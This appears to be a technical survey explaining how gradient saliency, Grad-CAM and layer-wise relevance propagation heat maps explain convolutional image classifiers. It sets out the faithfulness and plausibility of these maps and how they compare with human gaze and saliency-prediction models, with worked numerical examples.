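# Relevance maps, saliency prediction and visual attention as explanations of convolutional networks

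## The maps being compared and what each one claims

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "horse" or "grand piano". These networks classify photographs well, but the scores come without explanations, and the millions of learned numbers behind them mean little to a human reader. Researchers often explain a single decision with a heat map, a picture laid over the image in which bright colours mark the places that mattered most to the score. Vision scientists draw similar-looking heat maps to show where people look. Several research groups have compared the two kinds of map, and some have used one kind to filter or correct the other. What such a comparison can prove depends on what each map measures.

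### From pixels to a class score

Each convolutional layer in a convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across its input. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers take the earlier feature maps as input and respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. Steps between these layers shrink the grid, so late feature maps have little spatial detail. The final layers reduce these maps to one number per class, the class score.

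A final softmax function usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many explanation methods start from the score before this step. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman explained why in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they generated artificial images typical of a class. They noted that the probability of "horse" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Two networks often used in this field are AlexNet and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

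### Two meanings of saliency

In vision science, saliency is what makes a place in a scene draw the eye. Koch and Ullman (1984), in *Selecting one Among the Many*, gave the example of a red blob that is inconspicuous among other red blobs but stands out among green ones. They proposed that the visual system registers colour, orientation, movement and similar properties in separate maps and combines these into a single "saliency map" of conspicuity, whose highest point attracts attention first. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, turned the idea into a program that runs on photographs. The program had no list of categories and did not recognise objects. In one scene, the first location it selected was an orange telephone box, purely because of its colour contrast.

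Simonyan and colleagues used the same word for a different quantity. They began with a simple case. If the score for class $c$ were a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A real network's score is a far more complicated function, but close to a given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, much as a tangent approximates a curve:

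$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are now the gradient of the class score, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value. A colour pixel has three such rates, for red, green and blue, and the method keeps the largest absolute value. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map, called a gradient saliency map. Its bright pixels are the ones that need the least change to affect the score most.

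Because the formula takes the absolute value, a pixel that would lower the score looks the same as one that would raise it. The map also measures sensitivity rather than contribution. In the weighted-sum case, a pixel contributes its weight times its value, so a pixel with the value zero adds nothing to the score but still appears bright if its weight is large.

The word "saliency" has caused confusion because it refers to both visual conspicuity and the gradient of a class score. In *Beyond saliency*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2017) credit Simonyan and colleagues with bringing saliency into deep learning, then argue in the next sentence that saliency models reflect real perception because they originate in neuroscience. That argument may hold for the line of work that began with Koch and Ullman. It does not apply to the gradient of a class score, which changes when someone retrains the network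 or picks another class, even though the objects in the image remain just as conspicuous to a person.

### Grad-CAM and other attribution maps

A gradient saliency map is a kind of attribution map, which scores the parts of an image by their contribution to, or influence on, a network's output. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) formally define an attribution method as one that takes a network, an image and a class, and returns a signed number for every location. A map without a stated class is therefore incomplete. Stating the class may still not specify the reader's question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions and may call for different maps.

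Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, objected that fine-grained gradient pictures hardly change from one class to another: in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the picture for "cat" and the picture for "dog" came out nearly identical. Their own method works on a late convolutional layer. It first computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$ in that layer, and averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each map:

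$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The average $\alpha_k^c$ serves as the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a layer had only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.3 for "horse". A cell with values 4 in the first map and 2 in the second would get 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4. A cell with values 0 and 5 would get 0.5 × 0 − 0.3 × 5 = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because they probably belong to other categories in the picture, and they found localisation got worse without this step.

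Grad-CAM's drawback is its low resolution. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so for the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which makes the maps look blurry. The smooth edges come from this enlargement and carry no information about the network.

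Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a relevance map by passing the class score back through the layers and dividing it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score.

### Gaze, attention weights and the word "attention"

In psychology, attention is the selection of part of the visual field for further processing. People usually move their eyes to the place they attend to, but they can also attend to something at the edge of vision while their eyes stay still, which psychologists call covert attention. An eye tracker records only where the eyes point. Itti and colleagues noted that gaze and attention can follow different paths under deliberate control, although attention strongly influences eye movements in free viewing. They also distinguished fast, automatic attention driven by the scene from slower, voluntary attention that depends on the viewer's task. Gaze data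 therefore always depend on a task, even when the task is only to look at the picture.

To make a fixation map, experimenters show an image to several people, record the points where each person's gaze rests, place a small blur on each point and add up the blurs. A predicted saliency map has the same format, but a model estimates from the image alone where people will look, and the map does not explain any classifier. Such models include the program of Itti and colleagues and networks trained on gaze recordings.

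Computer scientists also use "attention" to describe a module in some networks that computes weights while the network runs and multiplies the features at different places in the image by them. These attention weights can be laid over the image as another heat map. They are part of the network's computation, but researchers dispute whether they explain its output.

Some papers also use "attention" loosely, for whatever an attribution map shows. Li and colleagues write of the "attention areas" of AlexNet and VGG-16, networks that have no attention module. Nine years later, Stefani and colleagues still describe their comparison of attribution maps with eye-tracking data as one between the model's attention and human perception. Selvaraju and colleagues were more careful when they applied Grad-CAM to an image-captioning network, noting that it lacked an explicit attention mechanism. Before accepting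 a claim that a network's attention matches human attention, readers should check what was measured. Often the evidence is that a Grad-CAM map resembled a fixation map, and nobody measured attention weights or covert attention.

| Map | System it describes | How researchers obtain it | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | The classifier, for one image and one class | Derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | As a measure of tiny changes, only a faulty calculation; as an account of what the network used, bright areas whose removal hardly alters the score |
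| Grad-CAM map | The classifier, from one late layer onwards | Feature maps weighted by their average gradient, then enlarged | Covering the bright areas barely lowers the class score |
| Relevance map | The classifier, for one image and one class | Class score divided backwards through the layers | Pixels with large shares have little effect on the score |
| Fixation map | The people who viewed the image, under one task | Eye tracking, then smoothing | Poor calibration, too few viewers, or a different task from the one stated |
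| Predicted saliency map | People in general, by estimate | A model's calculation from the image | New viewers look elsewhere |
| Map of attention weights | One module inside the network | Values copied out while the network runs | As a record, only a copying error; as an explanation, very different weights that give the same output |

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The last column of the table mixes two standards that researchers have often confused. An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it correctly shows what the network used, and plausible to the extent that it looks reasonable to people or matches human data. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies equally to images. Their example of the danger of confusing the two is a judge who sees a convincing but incorrect explanation of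 a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argued that human judgement can never measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Researchers can treat the map as a set of claims and test them on the network. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of the image one at a time, recorded how far the class score moved, and checked whether the patches that moved it most were also bright on the map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a finer-grained gradient method. Even 0.254 is a weak correlation, and their conclusion that Grad-CAM is "more faithful" only compares it with other methods.

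A map that looks more precise can be less faithful to the network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 photographs of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond. Grad-CAM scored better on every measure of faithfulness, although most people would probably choose the tighter map. When the researchers showed the network only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average. Some of that fall may come from the masking itself, because a mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the training set. Existing tests of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations in opposite order, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026)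 documents. Jacovi and Goldberg had already recommended treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Plausibility is easier to measure. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical imaging, counts a heat map as plausible if it coincides with the areas a radiologist considers relevant, and lists human attention maps among the possible standards for comparison. By that definition, every comparison of an attribution map with a fixation map measures plausibility, as does every test of whether the map finds the object. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a 2013 object-localisation contest and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. A network that recognises an object by its surroundings would do badly in such a contest even if its map were perfectly faithful.

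Training methods can also rank differently on the two standards. In the experiments of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the methods that made attribution maps most plausible were not the ones that most reduced classifiers' reliance on shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to accompany a class in the training images.

### One photograph, six maps

In an invented example, a network gives its highest score to "horse" for a photograph of a woman riding a horse past a parked trailer. Many horses in the example's training photographs stood beside trailers, and the network has come to rely on that association.

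The gradient saliency map shows which pixels would move the horse score most, in either direction, if altered slightly. The Grad-CAM map shows which broad regions contain features that push the score up. The relevance map shows how much of the actual score is attributed to the horse's head, the rider and the trailer. If these maps are faithful, the trailer should be bright on them.

A fixation map shows where people looked, which depends on whether the experimenter asked them to name the animal or let them look around freely. A predicted saliency map estimates where people would look, without using viewers or the label "horse". If the network has an attention module, its weights show how strongly the module scaled the features at each location, but not what later layers did with them.

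Viewers of such a picture may well look mostly at the rider's face. The fixation map and a faithful relevance map would then hardly overlap, even though neither is wrong.

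## How relevance propagation divides a class score among pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class score among the pixels of an image to show where the score came from. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for neural networks and for an older type of image classifier. The gradient of the score shows something different, which is how the score would change if someone altered the image. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains the difference using a photograph of a car. A reader can use the gradient to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" and a division of the score among the pixels to answer "what makes this image a car?".

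The method needs a trained network, an image and a chosen class. The network first processes the image, and the software stores each neuron's output, or activation. A neuron here means one cell of a feature map or one unit in the final layers. The chosen class's output neuron starts with its score before the softmax as its relevance, and all other output neurons start at zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons in the layer below that feed into it, and each of those adds up the shares it receives. This repeats layer by layer down to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Adding the relevance of a pixel's three colour values gives one number for that pixel.

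If $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, and $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ is the share it passes down to neuron $j$, two equations describe each step:

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

Every neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the total is the same in every layer and the relevance values of the pixels add up to the class score $f(x)$. This property is called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out.

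Conservation alone does not determine how each neuron should divide its relevance. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, acknowledged that different algorithms could satisfy them, and described one that satisfies them but divides relevance badly. Suppose a score of 5 is the sum of two contributions, 6 and −1. Dividing the score in proportion to their sizes, ignoring the signs, gives 4.29 and 0.71. These add up to 5, but the input that lowered the score now appears to be evidence for the class. A usable method therefore needs a more specific rule than conservation.

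### The propagation rules

The common rules all start from the contribution $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$, the activation of the lower neuron multiplied by the weight of its connection to the upper one. The upper neuron adds up its contributions and a constant called the bias, $z_k = \sum_j z_{jk} + b_k$, and passes the total through a ReLU. The basic rule, often written LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

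$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_k$ is close to zero and the shares become enormous. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small constant $\varepsilon$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

The added constant absorbs some relevance, so the pixel values no longer add up exactly to the score. The alpha-beta rule avoids small denominators in another way, by treating positive contributions $z^+$ and negative contributions $z^-$ separately:

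$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha-\beta=1,\ \beta\ge 0$$

Bach and colleagues wrote the same rule with a plus sign and the condition $\alpha+\beta=1$, so a $\beta$ of 1 in one paper can correspond to −1 in another. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, only positive contributions receive relevance. This version is also called LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ or LRP-$z^+$, and Montavon and colleagues note that a separate method, Excitation Backprop, also uses it.

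The gamma rule modifies the basic rule by multiplying every positive weight by $1+\gamma$. It is identical to the basic rule at $\gamma=0$ and approaches the positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) traces the gamma rule to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019).

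### A worked example

A network with two inputs is small enough to calculate by hand. Let the inputs be $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, with two neurons between input and output and no biases:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)=3,\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2)=1,\qquad f=2h_1-h_2=5$$

Under the basic rule, the output's relevance of 5 is divided in proportion to the contributions 6 and −1, so $h_1$ receives 6 and $h_2$ receives −1. A third of the relevance at $h_1$, or 2, goes to $x_1$, and the other 4 goes to $x_2$. The contributions to $h_2$ are 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, which sum to 1. Dividing the relevance of −1 at $h_2$ in these proportions gives −2 to $x_1$ and +1 to $x_2$. Adding the relevance from $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $x_1$ a total of 0 and $x_2$ a total of 5.

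Under the positive-only rule, the output passes its whole score of 5 to $h_1$, because $h_2$ contributed negatively. A third of that goes to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, giving about 1.67 and 3.33. The other rule also conserves the score of 5 but assigns none of it to $x_1$.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, for comparison | 0 | 2.5 | not a division of the score |
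| Basic rule | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon=1$ | 0.42 | 2.92 | 3.33 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma=1$ | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
| Positive-only rule | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, as usually programmed | −3.33 | 18.33 | 15 |
| The same rule with the missing-negatives correction | −6.67 | 11.67 | 5 |

The epsilon row loses a third of the score because $\varepsilon$ is large compared with the activations in such a small network. The relevance sums to 15 under the alpha-beta rule because $h_1$ has no negative contributions. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the rule distributes twice a neuron's relevance through its positive contributions and subtracts the same relevance once through its negative ones, which leaves the total unchanged. For $h_1$, nothing is subtracted, so its relevance doubles. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal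 Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out this flaw, which they say the literature leaves implicit. In their small example, an output of 6 became an input total of 18. Their correction divides the relevance of such a neuron among its positive contributions without doubling it.

Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 4, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it to 0. The two drops add up to 6, more than the score, because the inputs interact inside the ReLUs. No row of the table gives 1 and 5, and no rule that conserves the score could, so removing the inputs does not show which row is right. A statement about an image's relevance map is therefore incomplete unless it names the rule, including the values of $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

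### Gradient times input, and why the basic rule fails in deep networks

The basic rule's result of 0 and 5 equals the gradient, 0 and 2.5, multiplied by the inputs, 1 and 2. This holds for any network made of weighted sums and ReLUs. Suppose the relevance of each active upper neuron is its activation times the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, $R_k = a_k g_k$. For an active ReLU neuron, $a_k = z_k$, so the denominator in the basic rule cancels:

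$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, z_k g_k = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, g_k = a_j g_j$$

The same relation then holds at each lower layer, down to the pixels. Gibaru and Nyiri prove it for networks that also contain max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small window. The epsilon rule stays close to this result when $\varepsilon$ is small. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the rule to a small ReLU network and notes that the scores resemble gradient times input and share that method's implicit reference point of zero. An input of zero gets no relevance, however much the network depends on it being zero. In photographs, zero may mean black or the average colour, depending on how the software prepares the image.

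In a deep network, noise in the gradient also makes the basic rule's maps noisy. Samek and colleagues explain that gradients in deep networks change erratically between nearly identical inputs, and they recommend the rule only for simple functions such as the topmost layers. When Gibaru and Nyiri added a barely perceptible disturbance (standard deviation $10^{-5}$) to the image given to VGG-16, the basic rule's map changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules. On 200 photographs, half of the basic rule's pixel relevance was negative, and the signs alternated from pixel to pixel. On average, the rule assigned 92% of the class score to the biases and 8% to the image, whereas the positive-only rule assigned 16% to the biases.

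In the same experiment, the researchers tested faithfulness by blurring patches in order of relevance and recording the effect on the class score. The basic rule scored 0.053 for faithfulness, hardly better than a random map at −0.001, while the positive-only rule scored 0.431. The basic rule has the simplest justification, but it gave nearly useless maps of a real network, which explains why researchers have kept designing other rules.

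### Which rules researchers use in which layers

Montavon and colleagues recommended the positive-only rule as the default for hidden layers, the layers between input and output. If the maps were too diffuse, or the user needed to see evidence against the class, they suggested $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$. That setting had worked well on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. They also advised choosing networks with few fully connected layers, because relevance spreads too widely in these layers, where every neuron receives input from the entire layer below.

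Pixels need separate treatment because, unlike ReLU activations, they can take negative values after preprocessing. When the lowest and highest possible values of a pixel are $l_i$ and $h_i$, Montavon and colleagues recommend a first-layer rule that replaces the usual contribution with

$$c_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, and $w_{ij}^-$ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise. Each first-layer neuron divides its relevance among the pixels in proportion to $c_{ij}$. The rule therefore measures each pixel's contribution from the extreme value least favourable to the neuron, so a black pixel can receive relevance. For inputs without fixed limits, a simpler rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, $w_{ij}^2$. This rule ignores the pixel values, so within any one filter's window it divides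 relevance in the same proportions for every image. Some of the fine texture in such a map therefore comes from the first-layer filters rather than the image.

Later work has mostly combined rules. Samek and colleagues use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers below. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies a similar combination to networks that classify tissue images, with the epsilon rule ($\varepsilon=1$) in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies game-playing agents that take images as input, uses the squared-weight rule in the first layer and the alpha-beta rule, with $\beta=0$ in some cases and $\beta=1$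 in others. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the epsilon rule works well for language, while convolutional layers do better with the alpha-beta or gamma rule.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, reports that maps from combined rules are empirically more faithful than maps from any single rule. It assigns the gamma rule to the upper layers, whereas Samek and colleagues assign it to convolutional layers in general, so even the standard combination varies. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), Gibaru and Nyiri objected that users have to adjust the parameters or mix the rules for each dataset.

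Pooling layers also require a choice about how to divide relevance. Bach and colleagues passed all the relevance of a max-pooling window to the largest value in it. Montavon and colleagues preferred to divide it in proportion to the activations, so that a tiny change in the image cannot move all the relevance from one place to another. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the positive-only rule lost part of the score and the basic rule no longer matched gradient times input.

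### What the theory justifies

The rules began as reasonable guesses, and researchers have since tried to derive them from theory in two ways. In deep Taylor decomposition, the researcher takes one neuron at a time and searches for a nearby set of inputs at which its relevance would be zero. The difference between the actual inputs and that reference point determines each input's share of the relevance. In the worked network, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2)$ falls to zero if $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0.5 and $x_2$ stays at 2. Only $x_1$ had to change, so it receives all of $h_2$'s relevance, as under the positive-only rule. Lowering both inputs to zero would give the basic rule.

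In this derivation, the choice of reference point determines the propagation rule. The derivation also assumes that each neuron's relevance is approximately its activation times a factor that hardly depends on the layer below. Montavon and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this dependence.

Gibaru and Nyiri instead show that each rule is the unique solution of an optimisation problem. The solution must conserve relevance and stay as close as possible to a reference flow, such as all the contributions from the forward pass or only the positive ones. The result is exact, but it depends on the chosen reference. They state that their theorem does not establish which reference is preferable or guarantee that the resulting map is faithful. Neither theory gives a user a basis for choosing between two rules that both conserve relevance.

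Rules that conserve relevance can also make obvious mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that some rules can assign relevance to an input that has no influence on the output. For example, let $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, where neither input can be negative. The output always equals $x_2$, so $x_1$ has no effect. With $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, the positive-only rule still gives $x_1$ a third of the score, because it ignores the neuron that cancels $x_1$.

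### Maps that hardly change with the class or the network

That example points to a wider problem with rules that discard negative contributions. A relevance map should change when the user asks about another class. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the rank correlation of the pixels' absolute relevance between maps for the two highest-scoring classes on 50 photographs. The correlation was 0.76 for the basic rule and 1.00 to two decimal places for the positive-only rule, which therefore ranked the pixels in practically the same order for both classes. Their corrected version of $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ also gave 1.00, so allowing some negative relevance did not solve the problem. This is a demanding test because the two highest-scoring classes are often similar, but the basic rule did distinguish between them.

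In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already found the same weakness in two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and a similar technique, which both discard negative values on the way back through the network. They concluded that these methods partly reconstruct the input image, and that the sharp pictures have little to do with the network's decision.

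Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this concern in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The network's predictions became meaningless, so any map that explained them should have changed completely. Gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps kept showing the object's outlines even after many of the upper layers were random. The researchers also pointed out that a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produces similar pictures.

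Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the test to LRP and explained the result mathematically. For a given image, passing relevance down one layer under the positive-only rule amounts to multiplying the list of relevances by a matrix, a table of numbers. No entry in the matrix is negative. Each column shows how one upper neuron divides its relevance, so without biases each column adds up to one. Take a layer with two neurons above and two below, and the matrix

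$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one class starts with all its relevance on the left neuron, and another with all of it on the right. After one layer, the first class has 0.7 of its relevance on the left and the second has 0.4. If the next layers have the same matrix, these shares become 0.61 and 0.52 after two layers, and 0.583 and 0.556 after three. The gap shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size with each layer. After ten layers it is less than 0.00001, so both classes end up with almost the same map.

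Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. The starting relevances, which carry all the information about the class and the last layers, can then change only the overall strength of the map. The pattern still depends on the image, because the activations determine the entries of each matrix, so the maps look specific and sensible. When the matrices have negative entries, as under the basic rule, differences between classes can survive or grow.

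The worked network is too shallow to show this problem, which only appears when relevance passes through many layers, as it does in VGG-16 and most networks used on photographs. If the worked network had a second class with the score $-h_1+4h_2=1$, the positive-only rule would send all of that relevance through $h_2$ to $x_1$. The two inputs would receive 1 and 0, quite unlike the 1.67 and 3.33 they receive for the original class.

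### Contrastive maps, mixed rules and the dispute over randomisation

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, accepted that ordinary LRP maps do not distinguish between classes and proposed a fix. Their method computes one relevance map for the chosen class and another for its alternatives, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps only the positive differences. In the two-class version of the worked network, the first class's map gives 1.67 to $x_1$ and 3.33 to $x_2$. The second class's map, scaled to the same total of 5, gives them 5 and 0. The differences are −3.33 and 3.33, so the final map shows only $x_2$. This correctly describes the contrast, since raising $x_2$ increases the first score relative to the second, while raising $x_1$ does the reverse.

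Gu and colleagues found that contrastive maps pointed to the named object more reliably than ordinary LRP maps. However, the values in a contrastive map no longer add up to the class score, and the map explains why the network preferred one class to others rather than where the score came from. If the two original maps are almost identical, the subtraction also depends on very small differences between them.

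Mixed rules address the problem in the upper layers by using the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions, so two classes can enter the convolutional layers with clearly different relevances. The positive-only rule still blends these relevances in the convolutional layers, but each neuron there can pass relevance only to the small window beneath it. Differences between distant regions can therefore survive, while the fine pattern within each region may hardly depend on the class. Users have more reason to trust the location of a map's bright regions than its detailed outlines.

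Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, questioned the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They showed that neurons with large activations in the intact lower layers are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output even after the layers above are randomised. An accurate map of the randomised network should therefore resemble the original to some extent. They also showed that a noisy map with no information about the network can score very well on the test, because noisy maps never resemble each other. In their experiments, the test ranked methods differently from evaluations based on how the output responds to changes in the image.

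These objections weaken conclusions based only on how similar maps look before and after randomisation. Neither they nor high scores in blurring tests undermine the matrix argument, which needs no randomised network, or the evidence from the correlation of 1.00 between maps for different classes. The positive-only rule scored 0.431 in the blurring test on VGG-16 but still failed to distinguish the top two classes. Both results are possible if most photographs contain one main object, because blurring that object lowers the score for almost any class to which the network assigns a high probability. On current evidence, a map made with the positive-only rule in every layer of a deep network shows which parts of the image activated the network strongly, but does little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

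### What a relevance map means when the method works

In a faithful relevance map, the value at each pixel is the part of the class score that the stated rule traces through that pixel's actual colour. Positive values mark evidence for the class, and negative values, under rules that allow them, mark evidence against it. The values can be added. Montavon and colleagues describe a study that summed the relevance inside and outside the box around an object to measure how much a classifier relied on the background. In the invented photograph of the horse and the trailer, such a sum could show that 40% of the "horse" score came from the trailer. The score would not necessarily fall by 40% without the trailer, as removing inputs from the worked network showed.

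Relevance propagation uses the network's weights, its activations on one image, and the requirement that the pixels' shares add up to the class score. It uses no information about human vision, such as eye-tracking data or measures of what stands out to a person, and it would run the same way on a table of weather readings. If a network recognised horses by a pattern that no person could see, a faithful relevance map would highlight that pattern.

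People influence the maps when they choose the rules. Montavon and colleagues advise switching rules when heat maps look too diffuse, and offer a way to smooth maps that have "unaesthetic features", although they also recommend comparing rules by their effect on the network's output. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes the original choice of $\alpha=2$ as a way to get usable heat maps. A researcher who selects a rule because its maps neatly outline objects is favouring maps that look right to people, which may explain some of the maps' resemblance to human gaze.

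## How saliency prediction models estimate where people look

Early saliency prediction models applied a theory of what attracts attention and needed no gaze recordings. Current models learn from such recordings, and most start from a network already trained for another task, often classifying photographs. A predicted saliency map and an attribution map can therefore be built from the same features, although the first estimates where people look and the second estimates which parts of an image influenced a network's output.

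### The recordings that models learn from

Most gaze collections come from free viewing, in which people look at each picture for a few seconds without a task. For MIT1003, 15 people viewed each of 1,003 photographs for three seconds, according to the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *datasets* page. CAT2000, with 24 observers, has 2,000 training images and 2,000 test images from 20 categories, including ordinary photographs, sketches, cartoons and fractals. The benchmark keeps the fixations secret for the CAT2000 test images, the 300-image set MIT300 and COCO-Freeview so that developers cannot train on them.

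Eye tracking is slow and expensive, so the largest collection, SALICON, uses mouse movements instead. Participants inspected a blurred picture by moving the mouse, which sharpened the area around the cursor. SALICON covers 20,000 images, and *Learning Saliency From Fixations* (Djilali, McGuiness and O'Connor, 2023) reports about 16 viewers per image. Developers often train a model on SALICON, then adjust it on real eye-tracking data.

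Making a fixation map requires choosing how far to blur each recorded fixation. Many researchers use one degree of visual angle, which is about 35 pixels in MIT1003. In *Raising the Ceiling*, Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) tested how well maps made from some viewers' fixations predicted those of another viewer. The usual blur did so badly that they recommend abandoning it. A fixed blur smears tight clusters of fixations on small faces and leaves isolated fixations as separate spots, so they vary the blur width with the local density of fixations.

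### Hand-built models of contrast

The 1998 model of Itti, Koch and Niebur measures local contrast in brightness, colour and edge orientation. In one photograph, it picked out an orange telephone box. The model makes copies of an image at several resolutions and, at each location, compares a fine copy with a coarse one, in which each value averages over a wider area. The difference is large where a small area stands out from its surroundings and close to zero inside a uniform area.

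If the model simply added up these contrast maps, a busy texture could drown out a single odd item. A normalisation step therefore favours maps with one strong peak. It scales every map to the same maximum $M$, finds the average $\bar m$ of the other local peaks, and multiplies the map by $(M-\bar m)^2$. With a maximum of 1, a colour map with one red blob and other peaks averaging 0.1 keeps 81% of its strength. An orientation map of a picket fence, with many peaks averaging 0.9, keeps 1%. The model combines the normalised maps into one conspicuity map each for intensity, colour and orientation, and averages the three:

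$$S=\tfrac{1}{3}\,(C_I+C_C+C_O)$$

The program turns the map into a sequence of glances by selecting the highest point, suppressing the area around it and moving on to the next highest. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses a similar procedure to take four fixations from each map it tests. One of its comparison models, Graph-Based Visual Saliency (GBVS), starts from similar low-level features but links locations in a graph and finds the conspicuous ones with a random walk over that graph.

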